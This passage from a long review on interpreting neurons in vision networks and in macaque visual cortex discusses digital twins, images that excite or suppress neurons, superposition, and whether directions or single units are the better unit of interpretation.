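The changes also varied from photograph to photograph. Gaziv and colleagues used the twin to look for one fixed pattern that would excite a site when added to any photograph, but the twin predicted that such a pattern would have no net effect. The effect of a change therefore depended on the rest of the image, and the changes contained no hidden picture of the site's preferred feature.

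Researchers could use the digital twin to change the firing of chosen sites on demand, yet someone comparing the two photographs would have no idea why the firing had changed. The optimized images for V4 are fairly easy to interpret, which helps people form hypotheses, but controlling the firing doesn't depend on being able to interpret them.

### Does a model that controls a neuron explain it?

A member of the 2019 team told Neuroscience News that the model is "already useful", whether or not anyone understands how it works. It is useful to someone who wants to change a neuron's activity, for example as a step towards a medical treatment, but that leaves open what we can learn about the brain from the model's success.

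A more ambitious view is that controlling a neuron's response is itself a kind of causal understanding. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents closed-loop image synthesis as a way to get from correlations to causal evidence. Many models can fit responses already recorded, but here the researchers change the image and the neuron responds roughly as its computer model predicted. Kar and DiCarlo go further and view accurate prediction as potential causal understanding.

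A good argument for this view is that a twin predicts the effect of every possible change to the image, so it can be used to answer far more causal questions than the phrase "responds to eye-like shapes" can. Someone who demands a short description in words may be asking for something that doesn't exist, since a neuron's responses need not have a brief summary.

By contrast, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) write in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* that "prediction does not yield interpretation". In their view, knowing which images drive a neuron does not reveal which visual features it encodes, and the computer model that found the images is itself opaque. The model is, however, much easier to experiment on than the neuron.

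A second objection is that a model may predict a neuron's responses without calculating them as the brain does. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used one twin to make extreme images for V4 neurons and another, with a very different design, to test them. The first used the fixed ResNet-50, and the second was a network with an attention mechanism, trained from scratch on the recordings. The two agreed on which images were extreme, which is reassuring about the images. But they calculate their predictions in different ways, so at most one of them could match the brain's own steps. Success at predicting and controlling responses doesn't tell us which, if either, does.

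Much of the disagreement comes from people using "explain" to mean different things. A driver who knows that turning the wheel turns the car has causal knowledge and can use it, even without being able to say how the steering works. Similarly, a successful digital twin of a V4 neuron describes how changes to the image affect the neuron's firing, within the range of images tested and with measurable errors, but not how the retina, V1 and V2 produce that firing.

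Controlling neurons through images is also a limited way to learn what a neuron does for the rest of the brain. The review suggests driving one area and observing the effect on another, but an image reaches V4 through earlier areas and excites many neurons that nobody is recording. Gaziv and colleagues controlled about ten sites, out of a vastly larger number in IT. If an image changed the animal's behaviour, the change might have nothing to do with the targeted site.

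An activity-maximization image shows only a small part of what the neuron's computer model contains, namely the input with the highest predicted response. Someone with access to the model could remove the eye-like shape, straighten the curve or change the background and see how the predicted response changes, but a viewer who has only the image has to guess these effects, as people did with InceptionV1.

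### The least exciting images

A neuron's model can also be used to find the image with the lowest predicted response. This only makes sense for neurons that fire before any image appears, because a silent neuron can't fire less.

The researchers behind *Dual-feature selectivity*, some of whom also worked on the V4 study, found that such neurons are common. They had accurate twins for 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron they calculated the predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest. Others, including 168 of the 205 in V4, had more graded responses, and these neurons tended to have a higher resting rate and to fluctuate above and below it. (There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, so the exact count depends on a chosen cut-off.)

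For the graded neurons, the researchers found the most and least exciting photographs and generated synthetic images to excite each neuron as much or as little as possible. A neuron's ten least exciting images resembled one another about as much as its ten most exciting ones did, according to a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. This suggests that suppression is selective, because unselective suppression should have left the least exciting images with little in common. In V4, the least exciting images shared particular contours, colours or textures.

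V1 was a useful comparison because textbook models of its cells make definite predictions. A simulated simple cell responds least to its preferred stripes shifted so that light and dark swap places. A simulated complex cell has no consistent least exciting image. The real neurons fitted neither model. Their least exciting images differed from their most exciting ones in several respects at once, such as orientation, stripe width and texture.

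To see how much each extreme matters for ordinary images, the researchers approximated a V4 neuron's predicted activity as

$$r(x) \approx a + b\,s(x, x_+) + c\,s(x, x_-)$$

where $x_+$ and $x_-$ are its most and least exciting images, $s$ measures how similar two images look, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. For graded neurons, activity typically rose with similarity to $x_+$ and fell with similarity to $x_-$.

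| Reference images for V4 neurons | Graded neurons | Selective neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least exciting | 23% of variation explained | 13% |
| Two random images | 4% | 2% |

Replacing either extreme with a random image made the predictions for graded neurons significantly worse. For selective neurons, only the most exciting image mattered.

Suppose that two graded neurons have the same most exciting image, a curved edge, but grids suppress one and fur suppresses the other. Their activity-maximization images would be identical, so a viewer would wrongly expect them to respond alike to a photograph of a fence. The viewer also couldn't infer a neuron's most suppressive image from its most exciting one, because the researchers saw no consistent relation between the two.

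Even together, both halves leave most of the activity unexplained. Noise can't account for the rest, because the 23 per cent refers to the twin's predictions, which are free of the noise in real recordings. A similarity measure better suited to V4 might raise the figure, but two images and a straight-line rule are clearly a rough summary of the twin.

The evidence for suppression in living neurons is also more limited than the evidence for excitation. The researchers never showed the monkeys the synthetic least exciting images. Among the test photographs the monkeys did see, the one with the lowest predicted response usually evoked firing below the resting rate. Gondur and colleagues provide independent support, having found suppressive images for V4 neurons using different electrodes.

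A photograph that strongly excited one neuron was more likely than a random photograph to strongly excite other neurons in the same area, including neurons in the other monkey. A photograph that suppressed one neuron often strongly excited some of the others and suppressed the rest. So the neurons seem to respond to a shared set of features, and a feature that excites one neuron may suppress another.

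### Describing the neurons in words

Lad and colleagues tried to turn these extremes into short descriptions that anyone could read and test. They used the same kind of twins, for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Use the twin to find the 15 most exciting photographs for a neuron out of 1.2 million and, if it has graded responses, the 15 least exciting.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model, write a detailed caption for each photograph, then condense the captions into a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron.
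3. Turn the hypothesis into prompts for Imagen 4.0, an image generator, and make new images from them.
4. Shift, rotate and rescale the new images to find the version with the most extreme predicted response, and compare it with the twin's responses to photographs.

The V1 descriptions were mostly about orientation, fineness of pattern and contrast, which agrees with decades of research. The V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron's description, for instance, was of a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

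The results were good by the test's own standard. As a control, the researchers applied the same shifting, rotating and rescaling to random photographs.

| Neurons whose best image reached the target | From the description | From random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation: top 5% of responses | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excitation: top 1% | 84.4% | 0% |
| V4, suppression: bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
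| V1, excitation: top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression: bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The result for suppression in V1 may be weak because fine differences in orientation and pattern are hard to describe in words, or because the image generator can't draw them accurately. A neuron's suppressive images may also be too varied for one description. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

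The top 5 per cent is an easier target than it sounds, because it includes 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs, while the description came from just 15. Lad and colleagues accept that reaching the top 5 per cent doesn't mean matching the original photographs. The descriptions also often failed to specify a feature's position and size, which is why the fourth step was necessary.

Random photographs are also a weak control. Images that strongly excite one V4 neuron tend to excite others, so a description of one neuron might do fairly well for its neighbours. A stricter test would use images made from another neuron's description. V4 neurons with similar responses tended to have similar descriptions, which is some indirect evidence that the descriptions are specific, but the correlation was only 0.36.

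The largest gap is that no monkey saw any of the generated images. All the responses in the table are the twins' predictions, and the twins, the captions and the image generator all depend on models trained on similar collections of photographs. The researchers acknowledge that biases shared by these models may inflate the results. The descriptions have not yet been tested on living neurons, a test that the 2019 images and the Baylor team's images passed.

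The test also goes only from a description to an image that should excite or suppress the neuron. It doesn't measure how well someone who reads the description could predict the neuron's response to an ordinary photograph, especially one that evokes a moderate response. A test of that kind, like the one for weighted sums of concepts in ResNet-50, would show how much of a V4 neuron's behaviour a one-paragraph description can capture.

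## Features spread over many neurons

A picture can sum up what excites a unit only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. The images optimized for this unit show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit isn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars have in common.

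The images alone can't quite settle whether a unit mixes unrelated things, because very different pictures can share a small local feature, as Wang and Ponce suspect of the pictures for PIT neurons. In InceptionV1, the connections between units are better evidence of mixing. One unit in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining signals from earlier units that respond to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car unit. Instead, the car signal goes to several units that mostly respond to dogs, so the network mixes cars and dogs after having separated them.

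Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units by using a different, overlapping combination of units for each feature. They believe this saves units for more important tasks. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish them. A layer of $n$ units has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so large layers have room for many more features than units.

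Mixed units also make a network harder to analyse. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the connection could stand for any of 25 relationships.

### Three features in two units

Suppose that a layer has two units, A and B, and represents three features:

| Feature in the image | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of (A + B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
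| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Clock | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

If an image contains a dog with strength $d$, a car with strength $k$ and a clock with strength $c$, then A's activity is $d + 0.71c$ and B's is $k + 0.71c$. The search needs some limit, so let the squares of the three strengths add up to 1. A's activity then peaks at 1.22, when $d$ is about 0.82 and $c$ is about 0.58, while a dog alone produces only 1. The activity-maximization image for A is therefore mostly dog with some clock, even if no photograph contains both. A viewer might conclude that A responds to dogs with round tags on their collars.

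The last column of the table shows activity along a direction, a weighted combination of units treated as a candidate feature. A clock produces 1 along this direction, while a dog or a car produces 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out the clocks, which no threshold on A or B alone can do. The threshold fails when an image contains both a dog and a car. At strengths of 0.71 each, they also produce 1, and A and B respond exactly as they do to a clock.

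### Directions found by grouping images

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to find the directions from the activity. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses k-means clustering, which groups images that produce similar patterns of activity across a layer. The average pattern of each group serves as a direction.

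To compare directions with units, they took the five photographs that most excite each one and calculated the average visual similarity among the five. Their usual measure of similarity, LPIPS, compares the activity that two images produce inside a trained network. They checked this measure by having a simple program take the choice test that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people. The program's agreement with people reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement was good only in earlier layers.

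Klindt and colleagues therefore focused on an early, 256-unit layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The top photographs for 256 k-means directions resembled one another more than those for the 256 units did. The directions also did better than the units in the simulated choice test, including when it used photographs that excited the directions and units only moderately. This advantage was largest when the program matched images by colour, a simple visual property, and smallest when it matched them by category.

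Even adding just two units together gave more coherent top photographs than the better unit alone for a good fraction of pairs, though for most pairs it gave less coherent ones. Adding a second unit helped least when the first was already easy to interpret.

Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to three sets of brain recordings:

- 449 recording sites in macaque IT, with 1,379 pictures of faces and other objects
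- 159 neurons in a macaque face area, with 2,100 pictures of human and monkey faces
- fMRI scans of eight people, who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs

In all three datasets, directions did better than single neurons, sites or voxels. In the first dataset, some directions corresponded to faces, and others to keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. In the fMRI data, directions also matched better than single voxels between people and between scanning sessions.

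These gains are hard to interpret because the method gives directions two advantages. First, an image scores highly on a k-means direction when the activity it evokes matches a pattern across many units, whereas its score on a single unit is just one number. Images that match on a whole pattern are likely to look alike whether or not the network uses that pattern as a feature. Second, a direction averages over many noisy measurements, so it should be more stable between scans than one voxel.

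One of the study's controls supports this caution. Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on untrained networks and found that directions were already more readable than units. An untrained network has not learned any features that it could store in superposition. The results are compatible with superposition, as they claim, but a difference in readability between directions and units doesn't establish it.

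### Testing people on directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, gave the comparison to people. They started from 80 units of ResNet-50, spread over 43 layers, and found a direction to compare with each unit:

1. Take the 300 photographs that excite the unit most.
2. Record the activity of the unit's whole layer for these photographs, as a table $A$ with one row per photograph.
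3. Find ten directions by non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table as $A \approx ZD^{\top}$. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and each row of $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in one photograph. No number in $Z$ or $D$ may be negative, so directions can only add to one another.
4. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest one across the 300 photographs.

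Participants then took a choice test like the one Borowski and colleagues had designed, with nine exciting and nine unexciting photographs as references.

| Experiment | Correct with directions | Correct with units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard test | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, an older network | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues made it harder to answer by elimination. They chose unexciting photographs from the same categories as the exciting ones, or from related categories when necessary. Directions still had an advantage, which was larger in deeper layers.

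The size of the advantage depends on how one chooses the direction. When Colin and colleagues instead kept the direction that was most often the strongest across a larger set of 2,900 photographs, people scored 81 per cent, not significantly better than with units. Both rules keep only one direction out of ten. If the original unit responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction may isolate the cats well, but an explanation of the unit must also cover the cars.

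It is also unclear whether ResNet-50 relies more on the directions than on the units. In the 2024 version of the study, removing a direction lowered the network's score for the relevant class more than removing a unit did, except in the earliest group of layers. The 2026 revision used a gradient-based measure, and by that measure the directions in ResNet-50 mattered no more than the units. People's better scores therefore show that directions are easier to recognize, but don't show that they are closer to the causes of the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people can group images correctly without understanding what causes them to belong together.

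The choice between units and directions can change which network looks easier to understand. ResNet-50 looked easier to understand than VGG16 only when people judged directions. Its directions were spread over more units than VGG16's, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign that its representations are more distributed and "potentially more superposed".

Some learned directions are also hard to interpret. In a 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find directions, hoping each would correspond to a single concept. People located the features best in networks whose features were active in small regions of the image (a rank correlation of 0.91, though across only six networks). When a feature responds to a large part of a scene, viewers have little to single out. The four general-purpose networks, which included CLIP and DINOv2, had less interpretable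 features than a network of the same size trained only to classify labelled photographs.

### What accounts of single units leave out

A researcher could describe every unit in a layer correctly and still miss how the units work together. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the units of AlexNet with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activity varies most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Relatively few components accounted for much of the variation, and they were significantly more interpretable than the units.

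Dey and colleagues also removed components and units one after another, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, removing components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing units did. This is partly true by definition, because removing the first ten components always removes at least as much variation as removing any ten units. The result is good evidence that a few components capture more of a layer's activity than the same number of units, but it doesn't show that later layers process the activity component by component.

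Another reason for doubt about single units is that a network may not need the property that makes them easy to describe. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, studied class selectivity, which they measured as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index resembles the one that Bardon and colleagues used to identify face neurons. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and close to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

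Earlier researchers had mostly silenced selective units in trained networks, with conflicting results. Silencing one unit can have little effect just because other units serve the same function, and it can't show whether the network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized the average selectivity of all units except those in the output layer, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

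In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to two fifths of its usual level did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it to about a twentieth reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network tested.

The networks might have kept their selectivity by moving it from single units to directions, which are combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had fallen too. This counts against a simple version of the case for directions, in which every class without its own unit must have its own direction.

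The networks Leavitt and Morcos trained learned to do without class-selective units from the start, so ordinary networks may still rely on the ones they have. Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. A unit that responds to curves would have a low class-selectivity index, because many classes of object contain curves, but it might be very useful. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Ukita in which silencing units selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than silencing less selective ones. Their own result is a reason not to assume that a unit whose image clearly shows a dog is important for recognizing dogs, but it doesn't show that selective units are useless.

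### Single units compared with random directions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether units have a special role in a network or whether any other direction would describe its activity equally well. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, and measured how well the image regions where each unit is active match regions that people had labelled with a concept. They then rotated the layer's activity, replacing the 256 units with 256 random combinations of them at right angles to one another, which loses no information.

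The rotated layer matched fewer concepts than the original, and the match got worse with further rotation. If readable units were just typical directions, the two layers should have matched about the same number. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop in a second network.

A likely reason is that most of these networks set negative activity to zero separately for each unit. A network that calculated only weighted sums could be rotated at every layer without changing its output. Setting negative values to zero breaks this symmetry, so the units differ from arbitrary directions. Klindt and colleagues give a similar explanation for why any units are interpretable at all.

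Bau and colleagues' result is consistent with the studies in which directions did better, because it came from comparing units with random directions, while Klindt and Colin compared them with directions found by an algorithm. Units can be more interpretable than almost all directions and still be less interpretable than some. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) accepts that rotating a representation makes it less interpretable, but also that a single concept involves several units and each unit helps encode several concepts.

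Similar evidence comes from the brain, in 159 face-area neurons that Irina Higgins and colleagues recorded and Klindt and colleagues later reanalysed. Higgins and colleagues trained 400 networks to compress pictures of faces into a few numbers, and scored how well each network separated the ways in which faces vary. In the networks that separated them better, individual numbers also matched individual neurons better. Higgins and colleagues concluded that individual neurons encode separate, meaningful properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found the same relationship in the data, but their directions matched the networks even better than the neurons did. Individual neurons may therefore correspond fairly closely to meaningful properties without being the best description available.

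The most thorough defence of studying single units is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each of these units responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves, starting with activity maximization. The others include photographs that strongly excite the units, artificial curves and rotated photographs. When they slowly rotate a photograph that excites one unit, that unit's activity fades and the unit for the next orientation becomes active.

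The last three kinds of evidence come from the connections between units. Earlier units that detect small pieces of curve excite the curve detector at positions that lie along a curve, and units that detect pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later units that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detector. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand to match this account, and it behaved much like the original.

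Someone with this evidence can explain, step by step, how changes to the image or the network would change the unit's activity. Someone who saw only the activity-maximization image would correctly guess that the unit responds to curves, but would not know about the inhibition or how the network builds the response. Olah and colleagues also accept that the units may occasionally respond to something else. Explaining a unit like 4e:55 would take longer, because each of the things it responds to needs its own explanation.

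### Do the directions belong to the network?

*Zoom In* includes the statement that features correspond to directions among three claims that its authors call deliberately speculative. One difficulty in testing it is that different methods find different directions in the same activity. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built an artificial layer of 28 striped filters that differed in only three ways: the width of their stripes, their angle, and the position of light and dark. They then tried to recover these three properties from the layer's activity:

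| Method | Stripe width | Angle | Light/dark position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | Found | Found | Found |
| Principal component analysis | Found | Missed | Found |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Locally linear embedding | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Each method makes a different assumption about features. Principal components must be at right angles to one another, which may be why they failed to capture the angle of the stripes. Non-negative factorization failed completely here, although it produced the directions that people found easier to recognize in ResNet-50. It may suit deeper layers better, where activity cannot be negative and features are more like parts that add up. Colin and colleagues chose it over sparse autoencoders because autoencoders can learn directions that no image could produce in such a layer, and their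 results are sensitive to training settings.

Researchers also choose how many directions to extract. Klindt and colleagues extracted sets of 128, 256 and 512 directions from the same layer and found the sets about equally readable. Readability therefore gives no reason to prefer one set over the others, and they can't all be the complete list of the network's features.

Interventions provide a better test. If the network uses a direction as a feature, changing the activity along it should change the later layers as its description predicts and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Tracing its connections, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, would be a stronger test still. Matching photographs can suggest that a direction is worth testing, but they can do the same for a single unit.

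### Maximizing a direction instead of a unit

Replacing a mixed unit with a direction doesn't remove the blending from its picture. In the example with two units, the direction for clocks is

$$\frac{A+B}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.71d + 0.71k + c.$$

With the same limit on the strengths, the direction's response peaks at 1.41, for an image containing a clock at strength 0.71 and a dog and a car at 0.5 each. The clock accounts for half of the total squared strength, which is the largest share any weighting of A and B can give it. The direction is exactly right for clocks and identifies them in photographs that contain one thing at a time, but its activity-maximization image mixes a clock with a dog and a car.

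The blending happens because superposition relies on some features rarely appearing together, while the search can still combine them. An image prior that kept the search close to ordinary photographs could prevent this, but strong priors also add content unrelated to the unit.

Subtraction can isolate some features. The direction $A - B$ equals $d - k$, so the clock cancels out and the image that maximizes activity along this direction shows only a dog. Bashivan and colleagues did something similar when they drove one V4 site while keeping activity at neighbouring sites low. But no subtraction can isolate the clock, because every weighting of A and B that responds to clocks also responds to dogs or cars.

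In larger layers, any two features overlap less, but there are many more features. In most of the transformers that Colin and colleagues studied in 2026, the sparse autoencoder described 768 numbers with 7,680 features. If the features' directions were random, two of them would typically overlap by about 0.04, and half of the overlaps would be positive. At the maximum, the roughly 3,840 positively overlapping features would together account for five sixths of the squared strength. The target might still stand out to a viewer, because each of these features would typically be only about 4 per cent as strong. This is only a rough guide, because learned directions aren't random and no image can show thousands of things at once.

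In the 2024 version of their study, Colin and colleagues repeated the test with matched categories but replaced four of the photographs in each reference set with synthetic images made by MACO. Accuracy was lower than in the earlier experiment, falling from 85.1 to 80.0 per cent for directions and from 76.2 to 74.1 per cent for units. People still did better with directions than with units, but the synthetic images seem to have made the task harder for both. Colin and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that mixing two kinds of image may itself be demanding.

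The limitation that Geirhos and colleagues proved for units also applies to directions. Activity along a direction is a function of the image, and its maximum doesn't determine its values for other images. Dey and colleagues (2020) partly addressed this by making a series of images for points all along a direction. For one direction in the first layer of InceptionV1, the series shows vertical stripes becoming steadily finer, so the viewer can see which property of the image changes with activity. Dey and colleagues interpreted the series by eye, and they warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already expect.

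They also search for an image that produces activity in the same proportions as the chosen point, rather than as much activity as possible. In the two-unit example, a pure clock matches the clock direction perfectly, so adding a dog and a car would not improve the match. But an equal mixture of dog and car also matches it perfectly, so the search could end at either image. Dey and colleagues suggest that Ponce and colleagues' evolutionary search could be adapted to patterns of activity across many living neurons, where the same ambiguity might arise.
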